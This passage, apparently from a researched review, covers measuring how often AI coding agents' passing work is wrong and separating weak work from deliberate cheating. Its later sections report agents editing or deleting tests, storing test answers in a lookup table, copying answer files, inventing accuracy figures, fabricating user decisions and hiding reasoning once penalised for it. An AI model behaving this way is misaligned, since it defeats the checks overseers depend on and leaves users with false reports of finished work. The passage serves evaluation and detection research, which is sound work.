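Here d measures how far selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants that depend on the scoring model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. For example, if the gain peaked when choosing among 10 answers, it would fall to zero when choosing among about 740.

Better measures allow more selection. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the amount of data behind a learned score limits the gain from selection. This limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of human comparisons, so a much larger dataset raises it only slightly. These results are for learned scores and don't give a safe number of candidates for a fixed test suite.

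### Four rates that are easy to confuse

Studies of wrong or manipulated passes report four kinds of rate. The table illustrates all four with invented figures from a single evaluation, in which an agent makes 1,000 attempts at 100 coding tasks.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 60 of 746 accepted outputs | 8% |
| Share of checks that can be beaten | 40 of 100 test suites | 40% |
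| Share of attempts in which the agent cheats | 30 of 1,000 attempts | 3% |
| Gap between visible and held-out scores | 92% of visible tests minus 85% of held-out tests | 7 points |

None of these figures contradicts the others, because each answers a different question.

The share of accepted outputs that are wrong includes both honest mistakes and successful cheating. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, put it at 34.4% across five coding benchmarks. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, put it at 6.9% in one set of training data. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the agents, tasks and methods of deciding what was wrong all differed.

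The **share of checks that can be beaten** depends on which model tries to beat them. When Rajan asked AI models to write wrong fixes that would pass, one model succeeded on 22.4% of tasks and a stronger one on 57.8%. An ordinary agent may never try to do this, so these rates do not show how many of its passing outputs are wrong.

The **share of attempts in which the agent cheats** leaves out honest mistakes and may include cheating that failed. It also depends on the definition of cheating. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gives each attempt a suspicion score from 0 to 1, so the rate depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts and automatically records their use, which is more reliable but covers only the planted shortcuts.

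*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by the **gap between visible and held-out scores**. This gap averages over tests instead of counting wrong programs. If every program passed all the visible tests and failed 1 of 93 held-out ones, the gap would be about 1 percentage point even though every program was wrong.

It also matters which fixes a study counts in the denominator. Wu and colleagues describe one study in which testing tools flagged 51 of 189 fixes, and another in which they flagged 274 of 381. These rates don't show which set of tools is better, because the 189 fixes included correct ones, whereas earlier reviewers had labelled all 381 as wrong.

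### Auditing a sample of accepted outputs

Someone deploying a guard needs to know what share of accepted outputs are wrong, measured on their own tasks with their own agent and retry limit. The other three rates can help them explain the errors or anticipate future ones, but can't replace this measurement.

The way to estimate it is to draw accepted outputs at random and have a reviewer compare each with evidence the guard did not use. Suppose the reviewer finds 8 wrong outputs in a sample of 100. The estimate is 8%, but another sample might easily have contained 5 or 12. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval, where p is the share found wrong, n is the sample size and z is 1.96:

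[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

The interval runs from 4.1% to 15.0%, which rules out a rate of 30% but doesn't show whether the guard meets a 5% target. Rajan's larger sample, with 60 wrong out of 873, gives a narrower interval of 5.4% to 8.7%.

The sample size needed for a margin of ±E is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E²

If about 8% of passing outputs are wrong, estimating that rate with a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 110 audits. A margin of 2 points takes about 710 audits and a margin of 1 point takes about 2,800, because halving the margin quadruples the number of audits needed.

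If the reviewer finds no errors in a sample of n passing outputs, the true error rate among passing outputs is below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, finding no errors in 100 outputs puts the rate below about 3%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 outputs with no errors.

These formulas assume that errors are independent, but they often aren't, because an agent that misunderstands one supplier's invoices may get all of them wrong. In Zhang's audit of 2,821 programs that had passed the weaker tests and failed the stronger ones, 47.6% were actually wrong. Treating the programs as independent would give an interval of about 46% to 49%, but accounting for the many programs that came from the same tasks widened it to 36% to 61%. Sampling across many tasks, customers or suppliers reduces this problem.

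Reviewers also make mistakes, and a larger sample does not correct them. Rajan had two AI models review the same suspicious cases. Both marked the same 6.4% of the accepted fixes as wrong, and at least one marked 10.5% as wrong, a gap wider than the confidence interval. Having a second reviewer check part of the sample shows how large this uncertainty is.

The sample must also be random. Reviewing only suspicious outputs finds more errors per hour, but it overstates the overall rate if the reviewer treats those outputs as typical. Reviewers can run a targeted search alongside the random audit. In their cheaper method, Yao and colleagues audit randomly chosen programs. When a new test exposes an error in one program, they run that test on all the other programs for the same task. On three benchmarks, this method found 72.4% of the errors that a full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost.

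A builder who also audits some rejected outputs can estimate FA and FR. In the easier task at the start of this section, the guard accepted 746 outputs, of which 60 were wrong, and rejected 254, of which 14 were right. That makes 60 + 240 = 300 wrong outputs, so FA is 60 ÷ 300, or 20%. The builder can put these rates into the formula to predict results on a harder task. But the prediction assumes that the agent makes the same kinds of mistake there, so a new task, model or retry limit calls for a fresh sample.

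## Judging code that passes its unit tests

Software offers the most evidence on how often passing work is wrong, because researchers can easily rerun old code against new tests. In two large studies from 2026, about 20% and 26% of the AI agents' bug fixes that had passed their tests were wrong. Most were ordinary mistakes, such as a fix that handled the reported case but broke a related one. Tests also reject many correct fixes, so adding tests can make a guard better or worse.

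### The first measurements

Researchers first met the problem in automated program repair, where a program tries changes to faulty code until one passes the tests. GenProg, an early system, made random changes and favoured the versions that passed the most tests. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each.

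Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the fixes from GenProg and two similar systems. For comparison, they wrote Kali, which can only remove functionality.

| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a fix that really passed the tests | Bugs with a correct fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 |
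| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

GenProg had reported fixes for 55 bugs, but for 37 of them, none of the reported fixes passed the tests. Some test scripts ignored the program's output and checked only that it ended with exit code 0, which normally means it finished without an error. Of the 18 bugs with a reported fix that passed, 16 (89%) had no correct fix among those reported.

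Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 GenProg fixes that passed their tests were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or leaving a function early. For most bugs, only one test failed before the fix, so removing the code behind that failure was often enough to pass. Some of the deletions removed safety checks and created new security holes.

Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong fixes, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had fixed wrongly. This time GenProg found no fixes. The new tests rejected the wrong fixes, and the changes GenProg could make included few correct ones. This is an extreme case of the hard task in the earlier calculation, where most outputs that passed were wrong.

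People make this kind of mistake too. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which novice programmers' fixes to small programs passed the tests the programmers had worked with but failed independent ones.

### Fixes that pass on SWE-bench

Most later studies use SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. Each task gives an agent a project's code and a bug report or feature request. The agent's change must then pass hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code, and the rest already pass on it and are there to check that the change has not broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected after human reviewers had looked for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examines the SWE-bench leaderboards.

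The project's developers wrote the tests as part of the change that resolved the issue. They wanted to confirm that their own fix worked, and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix that someone else might write.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured how many wrong fixes pass the tests. They took 11,041 passing fixes from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025 and had GPT-5 write more tests in two stages. It first wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then wrote plausible wrong fixes that still passed, and tests to catch them, which is a form of mutation testing.

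The new tests rejected 2,184 of the fixes, or 19.78%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

One of the tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django can start the command-line program of the PostgreSQL database, which needs a password. The issue asked for Django to pass the password in an environment variable called PGPASSWORD, using the Python function subprocess.run. That function accepts only text in environment variables, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first:

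env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)

The fix from the leading agent leaves out the conversion:

env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd

The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so both versions pass. If a site's settings give the password as the number 12345, the developers' version converts it to text and still works, but the agent's version stops with an error. 25 passing fixes lacked this conversion, and they failed a new test with passwords that aren't text.

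Whether these 25 fixes are wrong depends on whether Django is supposed to accept numeric passwords. As Yu and colleagues summarize it, the issue does not mention them, and the expectation that they work comes from the developers' code. The difference would not affect a site whose passwords are always text, but someone else might reasonably expect a database password of 12345 to work.

Other errors are less open to dispute. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected fixes by hand and classified 47 as having faulty logic and 35 as incomplete, meaning they handled the main case but missed others. Most of the rest involved the wrong type of value or a mistake at the boundary of a range. Every category was a kind of error, so this exercise did not measure how many rejected fixes were actually right.

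The weak tests also make it hard to compare agents. The original scores of the top five differed by only 2.4 percentage points, but the new tests rejected about 16% of passing fixes from one of them and 21% from another. A customer choosing between two agents with similar scores would learn more from the rejection rates.

Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues repeated the exercise on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the best agent at the time scored 45.9%. The new tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

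### Why the measured rates differ

In November 2026, Zhang, Xu and colleagues made a similar measurement on SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* The table shows their result alongside Yu and colleagues' and three others. The figures for PatchDiff, a tool that compares how two versions of a program behave, come from Wu and colleagues.

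| Passing fixes examined | Further evidence | Found wrong or suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| 11,041 from 30 agents | Tests added by UTBoost, an earlier tool | 105 (1.0%) |
| The same 11,041 | Tests added by Yu and colleagues | 2,184 (19.8%) |
| 877 from three agents | All of the projects' own tests | 68 (7.8%) |
| The same 877 | PatchDiff's comparison with the developers' fix | 260 (29.6%), suspicious only |
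| 1,854 from a small model | Two AI reviewers and a script showing the fault (Zhang and colleagues) | 484 (26.1%) |

The top two rows cover the same fixes, so the twentyfold difference comes entirely from the tests. A low figure may just mean that the fixes were not tested thoroughly. The row for the projects' own tests shows that running a project's whole test suite, instead of only the tests selected for the task, exposes some wrong fixes without anyone writing new tests.

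The share of fixes that PatchDiff flags can overstate how many are wrong, because it flags any difference in behaviour between an agent's fix and the developers' fix. Some differences are harmless, and others involve inputs that the issue does not cover. Reviewers examined 77 of the flagged fixes and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but could not decide about the other 51. Between 29% and 95% of the sample was therefore wrong, depending on how many of those 51 were.

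Human reviewers often disagree too. In an older study described by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers assessed 189 fixes. Each fix received five judgments, and all five agreed on only 118 of the fixes. In another study, generated tests failed 16 fixes that had been labeled correct. Ten of those labels turned out to be wrong, and the other six failures were false alarms.

To avoid false alarms, Zhang and colleagues counted a fix as wrong only if two AI models from different companies both labelled it incorrect and a script then confirmed that it had broken something. The script had to give the same output with the original code and the developers' fix, and a different output with the agent's fix. One fix to pandas, a data analysis library, passed every original test but ignored an option called "into".

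This definition misses fixes that break nothing but solve only part of the problem. Both models labelled 36.6% of the passing fixes correct, and another 37.3% were undetermined. The count of wrong fixes could also be too high. Two authors each reviewed 15 of the fixes counted as wrong and agreed that 10 and 12 of them, respectively, were wrong. If those proportions held for all the fixes counted as wrong, the confirmed share would fall from 26% to between 17% and 21%, though 15 fixes are too few to establish this.

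Zhang and colleagues also found that wrong fixes were 19% to 36% of passes at every level of difficulty, including tasks that the model passed on all eight tries. Repeated passes on one task are weak evidence that an agent has mastered it, because the agent can also pass every time if the tests accept almost anything. Tasks that an agent always passes should be the safest if the false acceptance rate is the same for every task.

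Yu and colleagues studied agents from 2025 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues studied fixes written by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. Neither study measured the rate for the strongest models of late 2026.

Sometimes the problem is in the software that runs the tests. UTBoost reports errors in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs, and correcting them changed the verdict on 79 fixes in SWE-bench Verified. As with GenProg's exit codes, the recorded result did not match what had happened. Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the logs and a list of the tests that ran, with their results, so that a reviewer can tell a skipped test from a passed one.

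A project's maintainers apply a broader standard than any of these checks. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reports that maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. This figure is adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

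Maintainers can reject working code because it is hard to read or maintain, so this figure is not an error rate. METR also points out that the agents could not revise their work after comments, as a human developer would. The figure is still the most relevant one for a team that wants to know how much of an agent's passing code it could use unchanged.

### How easily a wrong fix can pass

Rajan tested the test suites themselves by asking Claude Sonnet 4 to write wrong fixes that would pass, then running them. At least one wrong fix passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model succeeded on nine of those tasks in the first round, and on the other five after it was shown why its earlier attempts had failed. On R2E-Gym, another training collection, it had one try per task and succeeded on 4 of 16.

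With samples this small, the 95% intervals run from 18% to 42% for SWE-bench Verified and from 10% to 49% for R2E-Gym. The results still suggest that weak test suites are common.

Rajan also used the published results of 134 models to estimate how much weak test suites raise ordinary scores. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, the models scored an average of 14.14 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks with weak suites than on the other 35. Rajan interprets the difference as inflation caused by wrong fixes that passed the weak tests.

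That estimate is much less certain than its 95% interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points suggests. All 14 weak suites belong to just two projects, astropy and Django. If models do better on those projects for some other reason, perhaps because they saw more of that code in training, the difference would appear even with perfect tests. Adding more models doesn't help, because all 134 attempted the same 49 tasks. Task difficulty may also explain more of the difference than the estimate allows for. Adjusting for human ratings of difficulty reduced it from 25.6 points to 14.1, and a finer measure might reduce it further. Yu and colleagues provide stronger evidence of inflation because they identify the individual fixes that fail.

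### When the agent builds the whole program

A bug fix changes a small part of a program that already works. An agent that builds a program from scratch has to make all the parts work together, and testing each part separately may not show whether they do.

SpecBench, the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, has 30 such tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each covering one feature. The held-out tests, an average of 93 per task, combine features that the specification already requires. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a held-out test can require all three in one query.

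Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the held-out ones. For the coding agent Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points across three methods of organizing its repeated attempts. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, but every model had one.

The gap also grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, which only one run in ten exceeded, rose by 27 to 28 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But length is a poor predictor of the gap for any single program, since the fitted trend has an R² of only 0.21. The longest group also had only eight tasks, so a few unusually difficult ones could have a large effect on the slope.

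The gap stayed above zero for all the agents throughout the search, and in several settings the worst gaps grew with more attempts.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking. They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets. This shows that the programs are faulty, but poor engineering would produce a gap too. Suppose an agent builds four features without seeing any tests, and each works 95% of the time, independently of the others. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time and a test that needs all four passes only 81% of the time (0.95^4), which is a gap of 14 points without any optimization pressure.

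The faults they found support this second explanation in many cases. In one database program, the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table, because each feature had its own code. The program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say this failure was not deliberate, and they found such failures far more often than deliberate exploits.

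They also tried showing the agents tests that combined features. The gap in the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could handle combined features when the visible tests covered them. In the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it hardly changed, which suggests that the agents found those combinations difficult. A more direct experiment would be to give some agents the specification without any visible tests. If their held-out scores were just as low, optimization against the tests could not be the cause.

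One case was certainly reward hacking. Asked to write a C compiler, the agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. The resulting program looked up each input and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

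Someone who wants to use the program cares about the held-out score, whatever caused the gap. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy, since hiding the tests would have made the lookup table useless but would not teach an agent to design a database whose features share information.

### Stronger tests can reject good code

Stricter tests catch more wrong fixes but can also reject correct ones. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 tasks and found that the tests for 53 tasks depended on details of the developers' fix that another correct fix might not share. They revised or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections.

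Without the 53 tasks, there are 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the passing fixes. Those tasks, about a tenth of the total, therefore account for almost a quarter of the rejections, even after the corrections. The main finding still holds, but its size depends partly on how well one team repaired the tests for those tasks.

Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is the share of tasks whose new tests had a problem, not the share of correct fixes that the tests rejected. Nobody has measured the share of correct fixes that the final tests reject, and it affects how to read the result. Suppose 200 of 1,000 passing fixes are wrong, and new tests reject 160 of these along with 40 of the 800 correct ones. The tests reject 20% of the fixes, which happens to equal the true share of wrong ones, but a fifth of the rejections are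 mistakes and 40 wrong fixes still pass.

Tests written by an AI model can be wrong. Rajan had a model write tests to block wrong fixes on 11 tasks, and 65 of the 105 tests failed on the developers' correct solutions. One test would pass only if Django's "escape" function turned HTML codes into ordinary characters, but the function does the reverse. Another repeated an argument in a function call, which caused an error before the test checked anything.

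An AI reviewer that read these tests without running them missed the problem and judged 10 of the 11 tasks repaired. Discarding every test that failed on the correct solution left 3 repaired. When the model wrote replacements for the discarded tests, the number rose to 9. It is therefore essential to run each new test on a solution known to be right, which is easy where such a solution exists.

Checking AI-written tests against the developers' fix only guarantees that they accept one correct solution. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) sets a stricter standard, using 82,579 candidate fixes for 619 tasks. For each task, a set of AI-written tests must fail on the old code, pass on the developers' fix, accept every sampled correct fix and reject every sampled wrong one. Wu and colleagues report that the best system met the first two conditions on 59.29% of tasks and all four on 9.21%. The sampled fixes were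 labelled correct or wrong using the benchmarks' own tests, so some of these labels are probably wrong too.

Strict filtering can reject many correct fixes. On SWT-Bench, another benchmark of AI-written tests, researchers used the tests to filter generated fixes. Of the fixes that passed, 47.8% were correct according to the benchmark's own tests, but the filter rejected 80% of the correct fixes.

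Developers' original tests are often too strict as well. Aggarwal and Hu had two AI judges look for tests that require details missing from the task description, and both judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public ones in SWE-bench Pro. One Django task is to stop a date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test passes only if the function returns exactly "0-0-0", which isn't in the issue. The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 88% of the others.

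If every fix that passed Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests counted as correct, each of those agents would have solved 33 to 60 more tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because 29% of the failed fixes passed even when the researchers applied the same procedure to tasks that neither judge had flagged.

On the same benchmark, stricter tests lower scores by an average of 14.6 points, and fairer tests raise them by up to about 9. The original tests' two errors, passing wrong fixes and failing correct ones, partly cancel, so an agent's original score may be closer to its true success rate than either correction alone suggests. This doesn't help someone decide whether to accept a particular fix, because each error affects different fixes.

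OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with two benchmarks in a row. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on that benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro. One reason was that models had increasingly seen the tasks in training. Another was that some tests rejected working solutions. Aggarwal and Hu cite OpenAI's finding that at least 59.4% of 138 tasks had such tests. OpenAI had picked those 138 because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, so the rate does not apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

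The problem is worse in unscreened training data. Of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks that Zhang and colleagues judged, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. They counted a task as faulty only if an AI model wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and the tests rejected it. Among the original tasks they used for training, 74% of those the small model never solved had this fault, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task that looks impossible may therefore have an unfair test. On one such task, adding a sentence that stated the missing requirement raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

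In reinforcement learning, these tests reward the wrong thing. One pandas issue asked for a warning that a feature would be withdrawn, without specifying the wording, but the test required the developers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence earned the reward, and four others failed only because their wording was different. Training on this group teaches the model to match the developers' wording.

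Zhang and colleagues then trained some copies of the model on 512 original tasks and others on 512 tasks that had passed their audit, with the same mix of difficulty. The copies trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, gave no such improvement on average.

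They also gave 143 of the audited tasks extra tests meant to catch wrong fixes. In a sample of fixes that had passed the existing tests, the new tests caught about a quarter of the wrong ones, but training with them made no detectable difference to the held-out scores. The model may have learned nothing from the new tests, since it passed them at most 1.8 percentage points more often than a model trained without them. The held-out scores could not have shown such an improvement anyway, because wrong fixes can also pass the benchmarks' own tests.

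## Telling weak work from deliberate cheating by coding agents

Held-out tests can show that a program is wrong even though it passes its other tests, but they often can't show whether the agent made an honest mistake or tried to get around the tests. Better tests help with honest mistakes, but an agent that edits its tests may edit those too.

"Deliberate" has to be defined by something researchers can observe. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, distinguishes mistakes from fabrication by the information the agent had. An agent that misreads a test log and reports success has made a mistake. In one session, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned an empty answer 16 times, and the agent recorded specific decisions as if the user had made them. The study treats this as fabrication because an empty answer contains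 nothing to misread. The evidence is stronger still when an agent mentions a rule against an action in its notes and then takes that action.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

One way to isolate cheating is to give agents tasks they cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to conflict with the written instructions. If the instructions imply that f(2) is 4, a "one-off" version of the task has a test that expects 5. A "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds one that expects 5, so no ordinary function can pass both. The researchers told the agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent that passes has therefore broken its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

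The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting versions and o3 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including code that behaved differently when it detected a test.

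A pass on these tasks proves a violation but not an attempt to deceive. In one case, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly worked out that a test made a false assumption about Python, reversed the test, and said so in its summary. It had disobeyed an instruction to stop, but many developers would have wanted the correction. In another case, an agent justified a wrong change to Django as "backward compatibility", and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was a pretext or a misunderstanding.

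The rate on impossible tasks also can't be applied to ordinary ones, where an agent can pass honestly.

### Three detectors compared on solvable problems

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested coding agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the visible tests and the script that ran them, and could change both. The researchers compared three detectors: held-out tests, an automatic check for changes to the test files, and an AI judge that read the finished program. They then reviewed the flagged runs. The table shows the results for three agents on the 145 problems with unambiguous tests.

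| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Heuristic | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Stored answers to tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the tests | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted the test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

A heuristic here is a method that works for many test cases but not in general, such as a program that solves small inputs correctly and returns 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned but not reward hacking, because it could be the agent's best effort at a problem it could not solve. Counting heuristics as cheating would raise Claude Code's rate from 2.1% to 22.8%, so the definition affects the rate far more than small detection errors do.

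Across the 154 problems, 14 runs passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacking, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a case. Failing only held-out tests was therefore a sign of cheating in just half of these runs. Three other heuristics, all from Claude Code, passed both the visible and held-out tests.

The alarm for changed files was even less informative about the quality of the work. On the unambiguous problems, every program that set it off was correct. Gemini usually deleted the test file after finishing, probably because it had learned to tidy up in training. This is still a reason to keep tests where an agent can't delete them.

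The AI judge did best. Using GPT-5, it raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and missed no cheating that the reviewers knew of. But the reviewers had only 12 confirmed cases, and they did not check every run that no detector had flagged. The result also may not hold for larger programs. When Zhong and colleagues tried AI judges on their impossible tasks, the judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the code is longer and the agents' excuses are more plausible.

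The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers. Codex stored the expected answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. These rates are very uncertain (the 95% interval for four out of nine is 19% to 73%), but they are far above the rates on fair problems. Unfair tests are common in coding benchmarks and may cause some of the cheating that researchers find there.

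### Shortcuts in longer tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) covers longer jobs, such as cleaning data, training a model on it and reporting the model's accuracy. Every job can be done honestly, but the setup also allows shortcuts, as many public benchmarks do. For example, a nearby file may contain the answers, or the visible checker may confirm that a report exists without checking its figures.

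The benchmark logs every command an agent runs and every file it opens. Software the agent can't reach recalculates the answer, and the benchmark applies fixed rules to search the log for shortcuts. It scores correctness and cheating separately, since an agent can cheat and still be right. In one run, o3 found a file with the required answers and copied them. Its output was correct, so no test of the output could have detected the shortcut.

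Thaman tested 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard tasks, while GPT-4o took them in 0.9% of cases, o3 in 11.8% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. A manual review found three false alarms in 50 flagged runs and no missed shortcuts in 50 unflagged ones.

These rates measure how readily an agent takes a shortcut, but they don't establish that it deliberately broke a rule. The instructions did not mention cheating or forbid the agent to read nearby files, so copying from one could be a reasonable way to save time. In another run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented accuracy figures for a model that was never trained, which is much harder to excuse.

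Shortcuts became much more common when jobs reached five steps. Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first one the agent can't check, because the grader uses hidden data. Making the setup harder to exploit, mainly by protecting the grading files and limiting what the agent could read, reduced the average shortcut rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

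*BAITBENCH* (2026) offers better evidence about what agents know. It plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. The seven agents tested took a shortcut in 57.1% of runs overall, and they often submitted results they had already recognised as invalid.

### What an agent's own account can prove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can show that an agent knew about a rule. In Thaman's study, models with visible reasoning gave an explicit justification for 72% of their shortcuts. In most of the examples, the model treats the shortcut as ordinary efficiency. In one, it describes checking a folder of precomputed results as "much more efficient" than scanning the raw data.

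The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found more direct evidence in cybersecurity tests, where the rules state what is out of bounds. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. But models often cheated without writing anything about it. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

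An agent's admission in its reasoning that it is cheating is useful evidence, but the lack of an admission is not evidence that it was honest. Developers can also make the reasoning less informative by training on it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes research in which models penalised for suspicious reasoning learned to hide it and continued to cheat.

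### Instructions, pressure and difficulty

Telling an agent not to cheat sometimes works very well. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the strictest instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, though o3 still cheated on 33% of tasks under the same instructions. Stricter instructions had much less effect on the SWE-bench tasks, reducing GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. In *BAITBENCH*, instructions that stressed valid results lowered the cheating rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

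*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. However, four models cheated more under these instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test system. A builder should therefore measure how a warning affects the agent in use. An explicit ban also removes the excuse that nobody told the agent the rule.

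Pressure to pass increases cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure, the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Giving GPT-5 a way to decline the task cut its rate from 54% to 9%. *Chasing the Public Score* studied users who kept asking for a higher score on a visible test. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both began to exploit the test's answers within ten rounds.

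The evidence on whether harder tasks lead to more cheating looks contradictory. Thaman made tasks harder by adding data and misleading files and tightening limits, but kept the same shortcuts available. Cheating rates rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude is too small to be reliable by itself, but the rise across all the models is good evidence of a real effect. Zhong and colleagues instead found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks.

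In Thaman's tasks, greater difficulty made honest work longer, so the shortcut took less effort by comparison. In *ImpossibleBench*, honest work never passes, so difficulty affects only the effort needed to cheat. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent has to understand a complicated program before it can get around its tests. Both results fit the idea that agents cheat more when cheating is easy compared with the alternative.

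### Audits, real sessions and user reports

Laboratory tasks are built to tempt agents, so they can't show how often cheating happens elsewhere. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, looked for cheating in ordinary benchmark runs, as Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. Most found the fix on the public web, and some found it in the project's history, which included later changes.

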